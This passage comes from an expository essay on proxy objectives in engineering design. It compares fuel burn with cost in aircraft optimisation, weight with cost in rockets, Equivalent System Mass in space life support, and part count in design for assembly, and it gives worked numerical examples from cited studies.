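where x* is the cheapest value of the design variable and k measures how sharply cost rises on either side of it. The penalty grows with the square of the error. If a wing 10% too large costs 1% more, one 20% too large costs about 4% more and one 30% too large about 9% more. A proxy that leads to roughly the right design is therefore cheap to use, and one that leads somewhere quite different can be very expensive. The number of engines doesn't vary smoothly, so in that case the small penalty reflects savings and extra costs that happen to nearly cancel.

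### The wing that swept back 88 degrees

Minimising a physical quantity also relies on the formulas that predict it. When Johnson first minimised fuel on the 200-seat aircraft, the optimizer returned an aspect ratio of 26, a span of 225 feet and a sweep of 88 degrees, which is almost parallel to the fuselage. The wingtips would be about 3,200 feet behind the point where the wing joins the body. The formula for wing weight handled sweep incorrectly, and once Johnson corrected it, the run gave a sensible wing.

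The wings also tapered almost to a point on all three aircraft, because the program's aerodynamics and weight calculations did not fit together properly. Johnson dealt with this by fixing the taper. The near-triangular wing in *Regularized infill criteria* comes with a similar warning that the simplified formulas for drag and wing mass are at the limit of their validity for that shape. Martins and Ning's point about optimizers exploiting weak formulations applies to weight and fuel as much as to money. An 88-degree wing is at least easy to recognise as a mistake, but a moderate error in the same formula might have produced a plausible wing that nobody questioned.

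### What a fuel objective leaves out

Fuel burn does not account for flight time, which also costs airlines money. Lambrecht, Varriale and Proesmans (2025), in *Co-Optimization of Mission Profile and Aircraft Design for Cost-Effective Climate Impact Mitigation*, assume that each minute of flight costs $14.50 for the crew and $7 for maintenance, and that fuel costs $0.70 per kilogram. A minute therefore costs as much as about 31 kg of fuel. In their model of a narrow-body airliner flying 4,000 km, fuel makes up only about half of the operating cost, excluding the purchase of the aircraft.

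Aircraft designed to minimise fuel fly slowly, and those with propellers can be especially slow. In *Climate-Optimal Aircraft Design and Fleet Allocation*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, Proesmans (2024) optimised a propeller airliner to carry 130 passengers 1,000 nautical miles. The cheapest design flew at Mach 0.61 (61% of the speed of sound), took 3.9 hours and burned 5.8 tonnes of fuel. The minimum-fuel design flew at Mach 0.39, took 5.2 hours and burned 4.9 tonnes. It cost 21% more per seat to operate, and the fleet needed 22,000 aircraft instead of 16,400 to carry the same traffic.

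Proesmans ran the optimisation again with a four-hour limit on the flight. The minimum-fuel design sped up to Mach 0.60, and its cost fell to $0.19 per seat per nautical mile, the same as the cheapest design to the nearest cent. But it burned 5.7 tonnes of fuel, which eliminated most of the fuel saving. The time limit removed nearly all of the cost penalty, but choosing it required a rough idea of what an airline's time was worth. Proesmans cautions that the model probably underestimates the cost of propeller aircraft and assumes more efficient propellers than manufacturers can make today.

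Fuel burn also leaves out the price of the engine that saves the fuel. *Preliminary Design of Low Cost Propulsion Systems* (1999), by Younghans, Donaldson and colleagues at General Electric's aircraft engine division, compares engines for a 160-passenger airliner with different overall pressure ratios. The ratio measures how much the engine compresses air before burning fuel in it. Raising it makes the engine burn less fuel for the same thrust, but the compressor needs more stages, the hotter parts need more expensive materials, and the engine gets heavier. Beyond a certain point the extra weight cancels the fuel saving on short flights.

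Younghans and colleagues scored the engines by net present value, which adds up an aircraft's yearly income and expenses over 15 years, giving less weight to later amounts, and subtracts the initial investment. They covered nine types of flight, with an average length of about 1,300 nautical miles. On seven of them, every engine carried the same load. On the other two, a limit on the aircraft's weight capped the load, so a heavier engine could mean less cargo and less income. On the longest flight, an engine that burned more fuel could do the same. Among engines with the same fan pressure ratio, an overall pressure ratio of 36 gave the highest net present value. Younghans and colleagues conclude that fuel burn fails to identify the best engine because it leaves out revenue. But operating cost also leaves out revenue, and it was lowest at the same ratio of 36, so fuel burn probably fails here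 mainly because it ignores the cost of buying and maintaining the engine.

Fuel matters more on long flights, where it may be a good proxy for cost. De Voogt (2024), in *Flying-V Design Optimisation for the Global Warming Impact and Operating Cost*, studied a V-shaped long-haul aircraft that carries passengers in its wings. The minimum-fuel and minimum-cost versions were nearly identical. Johnson also found that fuel mattered much more in the 500-seat aircraft than in the smaller ones.

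### Fuel as a measure of climate damage

Designers sometimes minimise fuel to limit global warming, since carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to fuel burned. Jets also warm the climate through nitrogen oxides and contrails, the trails of ice cloud that form behind them in cold, humid air. Both effects depend on altitude as well as fuel.

Proesmans expresses climate impact as the average warming over 100 years from a whole fleet of the aircraft, in thousandths of a degree. For conventional jets, the minimum-fuel design burned 7.2 tonnes per flight and the cheapest design 7.7 tonnes, yet both caused 26 thousandths of a degree of warming. A design optimised for climate also burned 7.7 tonnes but caused only 11 thousandths, because it flew too low for lasting contrails to form. Fuel was therefore a poor proxy for warming in these jets, but for the propeller aircraft the minimum-fuel and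 minimum-warming designs were almost the same. All the propeller designs flew below the contrail zone, so carbon dioxide accounted for most of their warming.

The full climate optimum is expensive, but most of the benefit is not. In Proesmans's dissertation, optimising a jet purely for climate cut warming by 64% and raised operating cost by 17%, whereas a compromise design cut it by 53% for 1% more. Lambrecht and colleagues let the flight path vary as well, so that the aircraft could fly at its normal height and dip below humid air only where necessary. They minimised a weighted sum:

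J = ψ · (cost / reference cost) + (1 − ψ) · (warming / reference warming)

The weight ψ sets how much cost counts relative to warming. At ψ = 0.85, a 1% change in cost counts as much as a 5.7% change in warming. An existing aircraft flown with this weighting caused 49% less warming for 0.42% more cost. When the optimizer could also redesign the wing, warming fell by 56% and cost rose by 0.32%. Setting ψ to zero for the existing aircraft, to ignore cost, cut warming by 55% but raised cost by 4.5%, so the last six percentage points of the reduction cost about ten times as much as the first 49.

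These penalties depend heavily on what the optimizer may change and on what counts as cost. For the V-shaped aircraft, de Voogt puts the penalty at 32% for a cut in warming of about 60% compared with a conventional aircraft. Proesmans estimates that a climate-optimal jet would reduce warming by 15 thousandths of a degree, with a standard deviation of 6.4 thousandths, and contrails contribute most of the uncertainty. Airlines would lose more than the rise in operating costs, because slower aircraft make fewer trips. When Proesmans assigned whole fleets to an airline network, the climate-optimal fleet had 21% more aircraft and earned 24% less profit.

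### Pounds in a rocket

Rocket designers also choose between several physical objectives. *Use of the Collaborative Optimization Architecture for Launch Vehicle Design* (Braun, Moore and Kroo, 1996) compares four of them on a rocket designed to carry 25,000 pounds to the Space Station and return without dropping any stages. The minimum-cost version weighed 183,100 pounds empty and 2.14 million pounds at lift-off, of which about nine-tenths was propellant. The table shows each design's values relative to that version.

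| Quantity minimised | Development cost | Dry weight | Lift-off weight | Velocity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Dry weight | 1.001 | 0.987 | 1.007 | 0.999 |
| Lift-off weight | 1.040 | 1.035 | 0.925 | 0.987 |
| Velocity change | 1.510 | 1.262 | 1.196 | 0.944 |

Velocity change is the total speed that the engines must supply, including the speed lost to gravity and air resistance on the way up. Engineers are drawn to it as an objective by the rocket equation:

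Δv = vₑ · ln(m₀ / m₁)

where vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass at ignition and m₁ the mass when the propellant has run out. With everything else fixed, a smaller velocity change needs less propellant. But a rocket cuts its losses by reaching orbit as fast as possible, and that takes bigger engines. The optimizer made the propulsion system 60% heavier to save less than 6% of the velocity change, and development cost rose by 51%. It stopped only because the team had capped the thrust at 1.5 times the rocket's weight. Without the cap, according to Braun and colleagues, the vehicle would have grown to "enormous proportions".

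Minimising lift-off weight mostly means saving propellant, which is relatively cheap. The optimized design burned only hydrogen, with no kerosene. Hydrogen gives more thrust per pound of propellant, but it is bulky and needs large tanks. Lift-off weight fell by 7.5%, while the rocket itself became 3.5% heavier and cost 4% more to develop.

The minimum dry-weight design cost only 0.1% more than the cheapest one. The cheapest used 16% less kerosene and had slightly lighter engines, but its dry weight was 1.3% higher. Braun and colleagues explain that engines cost more per pound to develop than most of the vehicle, so it is worth adding several pounds elsewhere to remove one from the engines. Dean made the same point with his example of aircraft subsystems.

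The 0.1% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the cost model behind it estimates development cost mainly from the weights of 17 subsystems, along with their complexity and technological readiness. Such a model will nearly always give a low cost for a rocket with a very low dry weight. Unless someone changed its settings by hand, it would not account for a thick steel tank that weighs more but costs less. It also leaves out the cost of building and flying the rocket. Braun and colleagues are right that minimum weight and minimum cost cannot be equivalent if they differ even in a weight-based model, and the real gap is probably larger than the one they measured.

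In their study, the cheapest design lifted off with a thrust only 1.036 times its weight and took about 20 seconds to rise 400 feet. Designers usually require a ratio of at least 1.2, so that a rocket with seven engines can keep climbing if one fails at lift-off. Adding that requirement raised development cost by 4.5%, more than minimising either dry weight or lift-off weight instead of cost did.

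### The case for a heavy, cheap first stage

Arthur Schnitt of the Aerospace Corporation argued in 1966 that rockets should be designed for minimum cost even if that made them much heavier. Operations researchers took a similar approach in the same decade. *A Nonlinear Programming Model for Launch Vehicle Design and Costing* minimises the total cost of developing, building and launching a rocket, with its weights and thrust as variables.

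The Office of Technology Assessment's *Big Dumb Boosters* (1989), written for the US Congress, describes the dispute that followed. American launch vehicles of the time descended from missiles, whose designers had to keep weight down. The Atlas rocket's fuel tanks tapered to nearly a hundredth of an inch thick and collapsed under their own weight unless ground crews kept them pressurised. Schnitt thought saving weight this way made sense for the small top stage but made no sense for the lower ones.

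According to a memoir published on the space website HobbySpace (2005), Schnitt borrowed from commercial aircraft design the method of calculating what an added pound costs in each part of the vehicle. A hypothetical two-stage rocket shows why that cost varies so much from part to part.

- The first stage weighs 25 tonnes empty, holds 400 tonnes of propellant and has an exhaust speed of 3.0 km/s.
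- The second stage weighs 4 tonnes empty, holds 90 tonnes of propellant and has an exhaust speed of 3.4 km/s.
- The payload weighs 16 tonnes.

The first stage starts at 535 tonnes and burns down to 135, and the second starts at 110 tonnes and burns down to 20. Differentiating the rocket equation gives the speed lost for each extra tonne:

- Extra tonne on the first stage: 3.0 × (1/135 − 1/535) = 0.017 km/s
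- Extra tonne on the second stage or in the payload: 0.017 + 3.4 × (1/20 − 1/110) = 0.156 km/s

Adding a kilogram to the second stage reduces the payload by a kilogram, but adding one to the first stage reduces it by only about 0.11 kg, because the rocket drops that stage early. If a kilogram of payload capacity is worth $5,000, designers should pay up to $5,000 to remove a kilogram from the second stage but only about $530 to remove one from the first. An optimizer minimising total dry weight would treat both kilograms as equal.

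Schnitt's group suggested replacing expensive lightweight hardware in the lower stages with heavier parts made to looser tolerances. Pressure in the tanks would push propellant into the engines, so the rocket would not need turbopumps, which account for about a fifth of the cost of a conventional engine. The group estimated that a rocket with 43,000 pounds of payload would cost one twenty-fifth as much as the Saturn V, which could lift 250,000 pounds. Its cost per pound would be a little under a quarter of the Saturn V's. A later study for NASA proposed a rocket that would weigh twice as much as the Saturn V and carry half the payload, but still put a pound into orbit for a quarter of the cost.

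Other studies found pressure-fed rockets more expensive than conventional ones, including a 1969 McDonnell Douglas comparison of 32 designs. In 1985 Martin Marietta and General Dynamics examined the idea for the US Air Force and concluded that a flight would cost 40 to 50% more, because the vehicle's much greater weight cancelled the savings on engines. Larger rockets also need larger launch pads. Someone whose company had looked at the concept in the 1960s told the Office of Technology Assessment, "the more we studied it the more it cost."

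Supporters of the heavy booster replied that the unfavourable studies used models in which cost is proportional to weight, so a heavy design could not come out cheaper. If the critics' models did work that way, the objection is strong, and it also applies to the results of Braun and colleagues. One reviewer of the government's paper answered that any good estimate adjusts for complexity. London (1994) sided with the supporters in *LEO on the Cheap*, a US Air Force report with a section on what it called the "Vehicle Weight Is a Cost Driver" myth. The favourable studies also had problems. Several experts complained that they neglected ground operations, which can make up more than half of a launch system's life-cycle cost, and most assumed a large increase in the number of launches.

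New materials had also changed the comparison by 1989. One expert estimated that a graphite-epoxy tank would cost about the same as a steel one for the same booster and weigh 38,000 pounds instead of 213,000. If that was right, the lighter tank was the better choice, and weight was not a reliable guide to cost in either direction. Production rate could affect cost more than weight or material. The RL-10 rocket engine cost about $2.5 million, while helicopter engines with a similar number of parts sold for $80,000 because factories made thousands a year.

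The Office of Technology Assessment said that none of the studies was definitive, because all of them stopped at the concept stage. It also doubted that cheap heavy launches would make satellites much cheaper, a less optimistic view than recent predictions about Starship. An expert with experience of communications satellites expected builders to use any spare weight to add capacity and extend working life, at high cost.

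### What reusable rockets changed

In 1989 the potential savings from reuse were still poorly understood. SpaceX now routinely lands and reflies the first stages of its Falcon 9 rocket, and its experience does not fully support either side of the older dispute. The engines use turbopumps, which Schnitt's group wanted to eliminate, and the company can afford them partly because it uses each engine many times. But the rocket also carries legs, steering fins and reserve propellant for landing, which reduce its payload. A design that minimised lift-off weight for a given payload would omit them.

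The effect on cost depends mainly on the number of flights. Suppose a first stage costs $40 million to build and everything else about a launch costs $25 million. Thrown away after one flight, the rocket lifts 20 tonnes at $3,250 per kilogram. If the company recovers the stage, the payload falls to 14 tonnes and each flight also needs $3 million of refurbishment. The cost per kilogram is then

(40/n + 3 + 25) million dollars / 14,000 kg

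where n is the number of times the stage flies. With two flights it is about $3,430, which is worse than throwing the stage away. With three it is about $2,950, and with ten it is about $2,290. The reusable version needs 43% more lift-off weight per kilogram of payload in every case, so minimising weight would reject it even after ten flights, when it is 30% cheaper.

*Multidisciplinary Design Optimization of Reusable Launch Vehicles for Different Propellants and Objectives* (2020) argues that the lightest design for a partly reusable rocket may not be the best, because a lower mass may not mean a lower expected cost. It adds that reuse has reopened the choice of propellant, which earlier designers had made for rockets that flew once.

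## Equivalent System Mass: converting every resource into kilograms

Engineers who choose life-support equipment, which gives astronauts air and water and deals with their waste, have to compare different kinds of quantity. One machine may be light but need a lot of electricity, while another is heavy and bulky but needs hardly any. Since the Apollo programme, these engineers have converted each machine's demands into the mass that a rocket would have to lift to meet them. A 1970 study by the contractor United Aircraft called the total "equivalent weight", and NASA has called it Equivalent System Mass (ESM) since 1998.

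### The terms and their exchange rates

Written out in full, the measure is

ESM = M + L + r_V·V + r_P·P + r_C·C + r_T·T

where M is the mass of the equipment and L the mass of its spares and supplies, both already in kilograms. V is the pressurised volume that the equipment fills, in cubic metres. P and C are the electrical power and the cooling it needs, in kilowatts, and T is the number of hours the crew spend running and repairing it. Each r is an exchange rate, in kilograms per cubic metre, per kilowatt or per hour.

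Jones explains that analysts get the rate for volume by dividing the mass of the habitat's structure by the volume it encloses. A steel module therefore has a higher rate than an inflatable one. The rate for power takes an extra step, because part of the power supply usually takes up room inside the habitat. Suppose a power supply weighs 650 kg, fills 3 m³ of a habitat whose volume rate is 17.6 kg/m³, and delivers 10 kW. Its equivalent mass is 650 + 3 × 17.6 = 703 kg, so each kilowatt counts as 70.3 kg. Analysts calculate the rate for cooling the same way, dividing the mass of the cooling system by the heat it can remove.

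The power supply needs cooling and the cooling system needs power, so the division of mass between them is partly arbitrary. Jones suggests checking the whole rocket, where every kilogram launched should belong to exactly one system.

None of these steps needs a price. Analysts do need to agree on the figures, and NASA publishes a common set for them to start from, as Anderson, Ewert and Keener did in *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (2018). In a NASA study of waste recycling on the Moon and on the way to Mars, Ewert, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trash or Treasure?*, used these rates:

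| Habitat | Pressurised volume | kg per m³ | kg per kW of power | kg per kW of cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar surface habitat | 190 m³ | 17.6 | 70.3 | 95.0 |
| Pressurised lunar rover | 32 m³ | 60.6 | 116 | 128 |
| Mars transit habitat | 400 m³ | 17.9 | 68.5 | 88.1 |

### A recycler against a supply of water

One of the machines in that study uses a plasma to turn rubbish into gas, and Ewert and colleagues assume that it recovers all the water in the rubbish. It weighs 31 kg, fills 0.23 m³, and needs 0.96 kW of power and the same amount of cooling. In the lunar surface habitat its equivalent mass is

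31 + 0.23 × 17.6 + 0.96 × 70.3 + 0.96 × 95.0 = 194 kg

so the machine itself accounts for only about a sixth of the total.

The simplest alternative is to throw the wet rubbish away and bring more water from Earth. In the study's waste model, a 30-day visit leaves 257 kg of rubbish in each habitat, of which 17%, or about 44 kg, is water. After four visits, the replacement water totals 175 kg, which is still less than the recycler's 194 kg. After the fifth, it totals 218 kg, and the recycler is lighter.

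The power source can change the ranking too. For a separate plant that would extract water from lunar soil, Ewert and colleagues assume a solar array that weighs only 35.3 kg per kilowatt. If the recycler could draw on that array, its equivalent mass would fall to 160 kg and it would be the lighter option from the fourth visit. In the cramped rover, where every conversion rate is higher, its equivalent mass is 279 kg and it is the lighter option only from the seventh visit.

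This comparison leaves out filters, water containers and the canisters that hold human waste. Ewert and colleagues include those, but not spare parts, and compare several machines with the present practice of squashing rubbish by hand. A negative number in the table means the machine saves launch mass.

| Machine | Ten 30-day visits, surface habitat | Ten 30-day visits, rover | One 365-day lunar mission | 850-day Mars transit |
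|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma unit | −184 kg | −117 kg | −977 kg | −249 kg |
| Steam gasifier | +54 kg | +124 kg | −340 kg | −289 kg |
| Heated compactor that recovers water | −40 kg | +8 kg | −246 kg | +19 kg |

The gasifier adds mass on short visits but is the best choice on the way to Mars. Recovering water has no benefit on that trip, because the crew's packaged food contains more water than the ship loses, and carrying a surplus would only require more propellant. The machines help there mainly by shrinking the rubbish, so the airlock used to throw it out can be smaller. A compactor that saves 246 kg on the Moon, where crews lose water on every spacewalk, therefore adds slightly more mass than it saves on the way to Mars.

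A greenhouse that provides 68% of the diet of a crew of four needs 4,384 kg of equipment and 26.8 kW each of power and cooling. At the surface habitat's exchange rates, its equivalent system mass is about 9,200 kg, more than half of which is for power, cooling and space. Ewert and colleagues found that such a greenhouse, paired with the plasma unit, would save mass overall only after four years of consecutive missions.

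### Why kilograms can stand for dollars

The argument for the measure is that a launch provider charges about the same for a kilogram of solar panel as for a kilogram of pump. A system's launch cost is then its equivalent mass times a price per kilogram, so the system with the lowest equivalent mass is the cheapest to launch. The expression λ·m + r from the bracket example applies here, with equivalent mass as m and launch price per kilogram as λ. If λ is very large, r hardly matters.

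Alan Drysdale, a Boeing engineer who did much to establish ESM, wrote in 1998 that the cost of buying space equipment could, as a first approximation, be ignored because delivering it cost so much more. In 1995, Drysdale had left out research and manufacturing costs because they were hard to estimate.

Jones argues that the assumption is often false. The International Space Station cost $30–40 billion to develop and only $3–4 billion to launch. Its planners did not use equivalent mass to choose its life-support equipment. They relied more on technology readiness, since well-tested equipment usually costs less to develop.

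Launch matters more for a mission to the Moon or Mars. Jones uses a Space Shuttle price of $25,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit and estimates that each kilogram landed needs about 20 kg in orbit, most of it propellant, so launch costs $500,000 per kilogram landed. The rocket stages add $13,500. Development costs another $500,000 per kilogram, and each year of operations costs 11% of that. The table compares Jones's breakdown of the total with that of a typical ten-year programme in Earth orbit. The last column repeats the planetary calculation with launches 20 times cheaper.

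| Share of life-cycle cost | Ten years in Earth orbit | Five years on the Moon or Mars | Moon or Mars, launch 20 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and definition | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Development | 40% | 37% | 58% |
| Launch and delivery | 15% | 38% | 4.5% |
| Operations | 40% | 20% | 32% |

Even in the planetary case, then, ESM covers less than two-fifths of the cost. Jones's planetary figures are all costs per kilogram, so the lightest option would still be the cheapest if every option cost the same per kilogram to develop and operate. But a recycler needs years of development, while a tank of water needs almost none.

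Suppose a crew can take 1,000 kg of water or a recycler with an equivalent mass of 600 kg, all of it new equipment. At Jones's prices, delivering the water costs about $514 million, while developing, delivering and operating the recycler for five years costs about $773 million. The recycler's equivalent mass is 40% lower, but it costs about 50% more. Jones advises against using equivalent mass to compare systems that recycle with systems that carry supplies and discard them, although that comparison is what made the measure attractive.

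### Pumps and destinations

Jones has two other objections, which apply even to someone who cares only about getting equipment to its destination. One is that the mass of a machine isn't fixed. In Jones's pump example, cutting the pump from 10 kg to 4 kg was worth up to about $600,000. That is $150,000 for each remaining kilogram, half as much again as the cost of shipping it, so developing the lighter pump can cost more than transporting it. An ESM calculation takes the pump's mass as given, so it leaves out both the possible reduction and the cost of achieving it. It also misses that a recycler may get lighter with development, while stored water and oxygen won't.

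The other objection, which Jones credits to the NASA engineer John Fisher, is that the cost of delivering a kilogram varies widely with its destination. Landing a kilogram on Mars requires about 20 kg in Earth orbit, but sending a kilogram to Mars orbit and back requires about 50 kg, because the ship must also carry propellant for the return. At Shuttle prices, launching those masses costs $500,000 and $1.25 million. Two machines with the same ESM can therefore differ in delivery cost by a factor of 2.5. Cargo sent ahead on slow electric propulsion would cost even less to deliver.

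### Crew time, which has no mass

Drysdale and colleagues added crew time to equivalent mass in 1992, on the ground that it was too large a cost to leave out. Nobody can weigh an hour, so analysts have to pick some mass that "provides" it, and they usually pick the life-support system itself. In 2000 Julie Levri, David Vaccari and Drysdale reasoned that if repairs take up half of the crew's working time, a mission needs two crews and two systems to get the same science done. Their formula is

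ESM = E · H / (H − h)

where E is the equivalent mass without crew time, H is the total number of working hours and h is the number spent on life support. A simpler version charges a fixed rate of E/H kilograms for each hour, which gives E·(1 + h/H). The two nearly agree when life support takes 10% of the time, adding 11% and 10%. When it takes three-quarters of the time, the first formula quadruples the total and the second adds 75%. As h approaches H, the first goes to infinity.

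Jones objects that no rocket lifts this extra mass. A mission can only add whole astronauts, and the penalty counts the life-support system twice. It is also unclear which mass to use, since the whole mission might weigh three times as much as its life support, and most of that mass also keeps the crew alive and working.

The value of an hour of crew time depends on what else the crew could do with it. Jones (2001), in *The Cost and Equivalent System Mass of Space Crew Time*, worked out limits on the rate for converting crew time into kilograms. If extra work means flying another astronaut, the mass of the whole mission grows roughly in proportion to the crew. If the crew can just stay longer, the work adds only the mass of the extra food and supplies. These limits are within a factor of ten of each other, which is close enough to settle some design decisions.

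But Jones argued that planners should not always charge what crew time costs to provide. The rate should be low or zero when the crew has little to do, to encourage more tasks, and planners should raise it when requests exceed the hours available, until the requests fall to a sensible workload.

The rate that converts crew time into kilograms works like a price. Suppose an automatic machine weighs 100 kg more than a manual one and saves 300 hours of work. At half a kilogram per hour, the saving is worth 150 kg, so the automatic machine is the better choice. On a long coast to Mars with an underworked crew, the rate might be zero, and the manual machine would be better even though neither machine has changed. The rate for power comes from the mass of a power supply, but the rate for crew time has to reflect scarcity, as the price of tin does in Hayek's example, and an analyst can't derive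 it from any piece of hardware.

Jones would report crew time separately from the total. In their study of waste recycling, Ewert and colleagues add up only mass, volume, power and cooling. This keeps the sum physical, but it means they ignore the crew's time when they compare a machine with squashing rubbish by hand.

### The defenders' case

In *Clarifying Objectives and Results of Equivalent System Mass Analyses*, Levri and Drysdale (2003) treat ESM as an estimate of transport cost, for choosing among options that already meet the requirements. They compare the choice to buying a car. A buyer can reduce most considerations to a cost per passenger mile, but has to judge safety and looks separately because they don't fit easily into that figure. They also warn that the exchange rates strongly affect the result, that analysts should never report an ESM without its assumptions, and that a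 1% difference in mission cost is no reason to prefer one technology over another.

Jones concedes much of this. Mass is an early and objective measure, and Jones thinks using ESM is much better than ignoring what a machine needs from the rest of the ship. Life-cycle cost is no more accurate early in design, since both give only a rough order of magnitude, and the development part of that cost usually comes from a formula based on mass.

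ESM also replaced a worse guide, "closure", which is the share of air, water and food that a system recycles. *Need for Cost Optimization of Space Life Support Systems* (Jones and Anderson, 2017) describes how researchers used to pursue closure whatever it cost to recycle the last few per cent. The greenhouse looks excellent by that standard, but ESM at least counts its 26.8 kW.

Jones and Anderson object that ESM, although it can include the mass of spare parts, has no term for the chance that a machine fails on the way to Mars, when nobody can send a replacement. They attribute the security of the space station's life support mainly to a second, Russian system of completely different design. Minimising ESM would give designers no reason to include such a backup.

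### An extension for missions with several stages

Some researchers have tried to repair the measure instead of replacing it. A 2021 preprint, *Extension of Equivalent System Mass for Human Exploration Missions on Mars*, proposed a version for missions with several stages, and Ho, Makrygiorgos and colleagues (2022) developed it further in *Towards an extension of equivalent system mass for human exploration missions*. They calculate a separate ESM for each stage of the journey, with its own exchange rates, multiply it by a location factor, and add up the results. The location factor is the number of kilograms needed at the start of a stage to deliver one kilogram at the end, which addresses Fisher's point about destinations.

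The standard and extended methods can give very different results. Ho and colleagues compared two ways of supplying four astronauts for 500 days on Mars, sending their equipment with them or sending it ahead on cargo flights. Before location factors were applied, the saving from sending it ahead was about 1.1% by the standard method and about 35% by the extended method. The standard method counted the surface equipment where the crew used it but not on the earlier stages, when the crew's ship had to carry it.

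They also propose a penalty for unreliable equipment. In its simplest form, it is a weight, roughly the ESM of the stage, multiplied by

1 − (expected day of failure / length of the mission)

If a 10,000 kg system for a 500-day stay has an expected failure on day 400, the penalty is 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 kg. Ho and colleagues add this penalty because a later mission would have to redo the lost work. A further term adds mass when the estimate is uncertain. These additions address two of the main criticisms, but not development cost, and Ho and colleagues call the framework preliminary. They kept crew time in the formula because it was standard, while acknowledging the arguments against it.

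### What cheaper launches do to the measure

Jones (2021), in *The Effective Use of Metrics in Space Life Support System Trade-Offs*, estimates that launch costs have recently fallen by a factor of 20 or more. In ESM, a kilowatt counts as 70.3 kg whether a launch costs $25,000 or $1,250 per kilogram, so the ranking of designs stays the same, but that ranking becomes less closely tied to cost.

In the water and recycler example, launches 20 times cheaper cut the cost of delivering 1,000 kg of water from $514 million to about $39 million. The recycler would still cost $488 million at the old development price, but that price is too high here because part of it paid for making equipment light, which matters much less when launches are cheap. With development at $50,000 per kilogram, the low end for equipment in Earth orbit, the recycler costs about $70 million and pays for itself once it replaces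 roughly 1,800 kg of water, compared with a break-even point of 600 kg by ESM.

Jones (2019), in *Program Promotion Can Distort Space Systems Engineering and Deny Risk*, concludes that carrying oxygen and water is now better than recycling them on quality, reliability, cost and risk. Two years earlier, Jones and Anderson still expected a Mars crew to need recycling, because a journey of many months takes so much water. Ho and colleagues also doubt that cheaper flights to Earth orbit will change the first crewed missions to Mars. I think the case for carrying supplies is strongest near Earth. A Mars ship can carry only a limited mass, and when a ship is at that limit, saving a kilogram is useful whatever the launch price.

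Jones's 2021 paper goes further and says that closure and ESM misdirected life-support research for more than 20 years and affected the spending of hundreds of millions of dollars. But it also says that researchers usually already had their projects and adopted the measures to promote them. If so, a better measure might not have changed much. Jones would keep ESM as one entry under launch cost in a longer list that includes safety, performance and readiness. *Comparison of Exploration Oxygen Recovery Technology Options Using ESM and LSMAC*, another NASA study, partly does this by pairing ESM with a broader scoring tool.

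NASA engineers were still ranking machines by ESM alone in July 2025, when Ewert and colleagues presented their results on recycling waste. Newer work also uses mass to compare designs. For example, Chen and Rangel (2026) set out to measure how much mass a spacecraft would gain or lose if its life support and propulsion shared resources.

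## Part count as a measure of manufacturing effort

Manufacturers often judge a design by how many parts it has. Anyone can count parts on an early sketch, before the team has settled on materials or suppliers, and engineers usually expect a product with fewer parts to be cheaper.

Each part creates a lot of work besides the making of it. Dewhurst and Meeker, in *DFMA*, follow one part through a company. A designer models it, someone gives it a number and a drawing, and a senior colleague checks the drawing. Buyers collect quotes and place an order. The supplier makes, inspects and ships the part, and then the company inspects it again, records it, shelves it, fetches it and fits it. Leaving the part out removes all of these steps. On an automated line it also removes a feeder and a fixture, according to lecture notes from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong. Fewer parts also usually mean fewer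 small errors in size that can add up. Similarly, in Johnson's smaller airliners, two engines cost less over the aircraft's life than four.

An engineer can tell without prices that a product with ten fewer parts avoids the work those ten parts would require. If fewer parts means more complicated ones, the engineer needs prices to weigh the work avoided against the cost of making the remaining parts.

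### Three questions and an index

Geoffrey Boothroyd and Peter Dewhurst, engineers at the University of Rhode Island, turned the idea into a method called design for assembly, which their company sells as software. Boothroyd (1987), in *Design for assembly*, lists three questions to ask about each part as it joins the product:

- Does the part move relative to all the parts already in place when the product is working?
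- Does it have to be made of a different material, for some fundamental reason?
- Does it have to be separate because nobody could otherwise assemble or dismantle the other parts?

If all three answers are no, the part is a candidate for elimination. The software also keeps one base part for the others to attach to, and treats screws, washers, rivets and cables as removable from the start. The number of remaining parts is the theoretical minimum, N_min.

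People often answer too cautiously when asked whether a part must be separate. Dewhurst and Meeker describe a motor unit that slides along steel rails on brass bushings. Many users say the bushings must be a different material from the base, because brass slides well and the existing base is made of something else. But a designer could make the whole base out of a material that slides well, and in the redesign the company machined it from nylon. Dewhurst and Meeker add that users tend to answer yes to the question about assembly when they can't think of a way to eliminate a part, so the minimum part count depends partly on their imagination.

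The method then compares an ideal assembly time with the expected one:

E = 100 × N_min × t_a / t_ma

The formula contains only counts and times in seconds. In it, t_a is the ideal time to pick up and fit one part, 2.93 seconds, and t_ma is the estimated time to assemble the whole product. The estimate comes from time studies, with time added for parts that are slippery, fragile or hard to line up. PALNI's *Example DFMA Analysis Using DFA Index*, a textbook chapter, recommends using measured times where they exist.

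### An electronics enclosure

Devenish, in *Conducting a Step-by-Step DFA Analysis*, applies the method to a simple electronics enclosure made of a housing, a circuit board, a cover and eight screws. The housing is the base part. The board needs different materials, and the cover has to be separate so that someone can put the board in. The minimum is therefore three parts, against 11 in the design. The estimated assembly time is 87.64 seconds, which includes marking a serial number, so

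E = 100 × 3 × 2.93 / 87.64 = 10.0

The software gives 11.76. The difference would be about this size if the program also applied its standard assumption that workers spend 85% of their time assembling.

Devenish first replaces the screws in the cover with clips moulded into it. The index rises to 17.63, assembly takes about 29 seconds less, and the labour cost, at $100 an hour, falls by $0.95 from $2.86. Replacing the board's screws with clips as well leaves only the three necessary parts and raises the index to nearly three times its original value.

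Devenish then asks whether a cover with clips would cost as much as a flat cover and its screws. The answer can't be found from the index, which includes only assembly time. If the tool for the new cover costs $30,000 more (an invented figure) and all other costs stay the same, a saving of $0.95 per enclosure at $100 an hour recovers the extra cost after about 32,000 enclosures. At $10 an hour, the saving is 9.5 cents and it takes about 316,000. At Devenish's assumed production run of 100,000, the clips would pay for themselves in the high-wage factory but not in the low-wage one, although the index is the same in both.

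### Products before and after

The published cases report large savings. Boothroyd's examples include a small sheet-metal assembly and a machined base for a cylinder. Slides from the company Boothroyd Dewhurst describe a locomotive component.

| Product | Parts | Assembly | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet-metal assembly | 24 to 2 | $0.98 to about $0.08 | $2.22 to about $1.00 |
| Cylinder base | Several pieces and 36 fasteners to one casting | 357 seconds to none | $128.33 to $51.87 |
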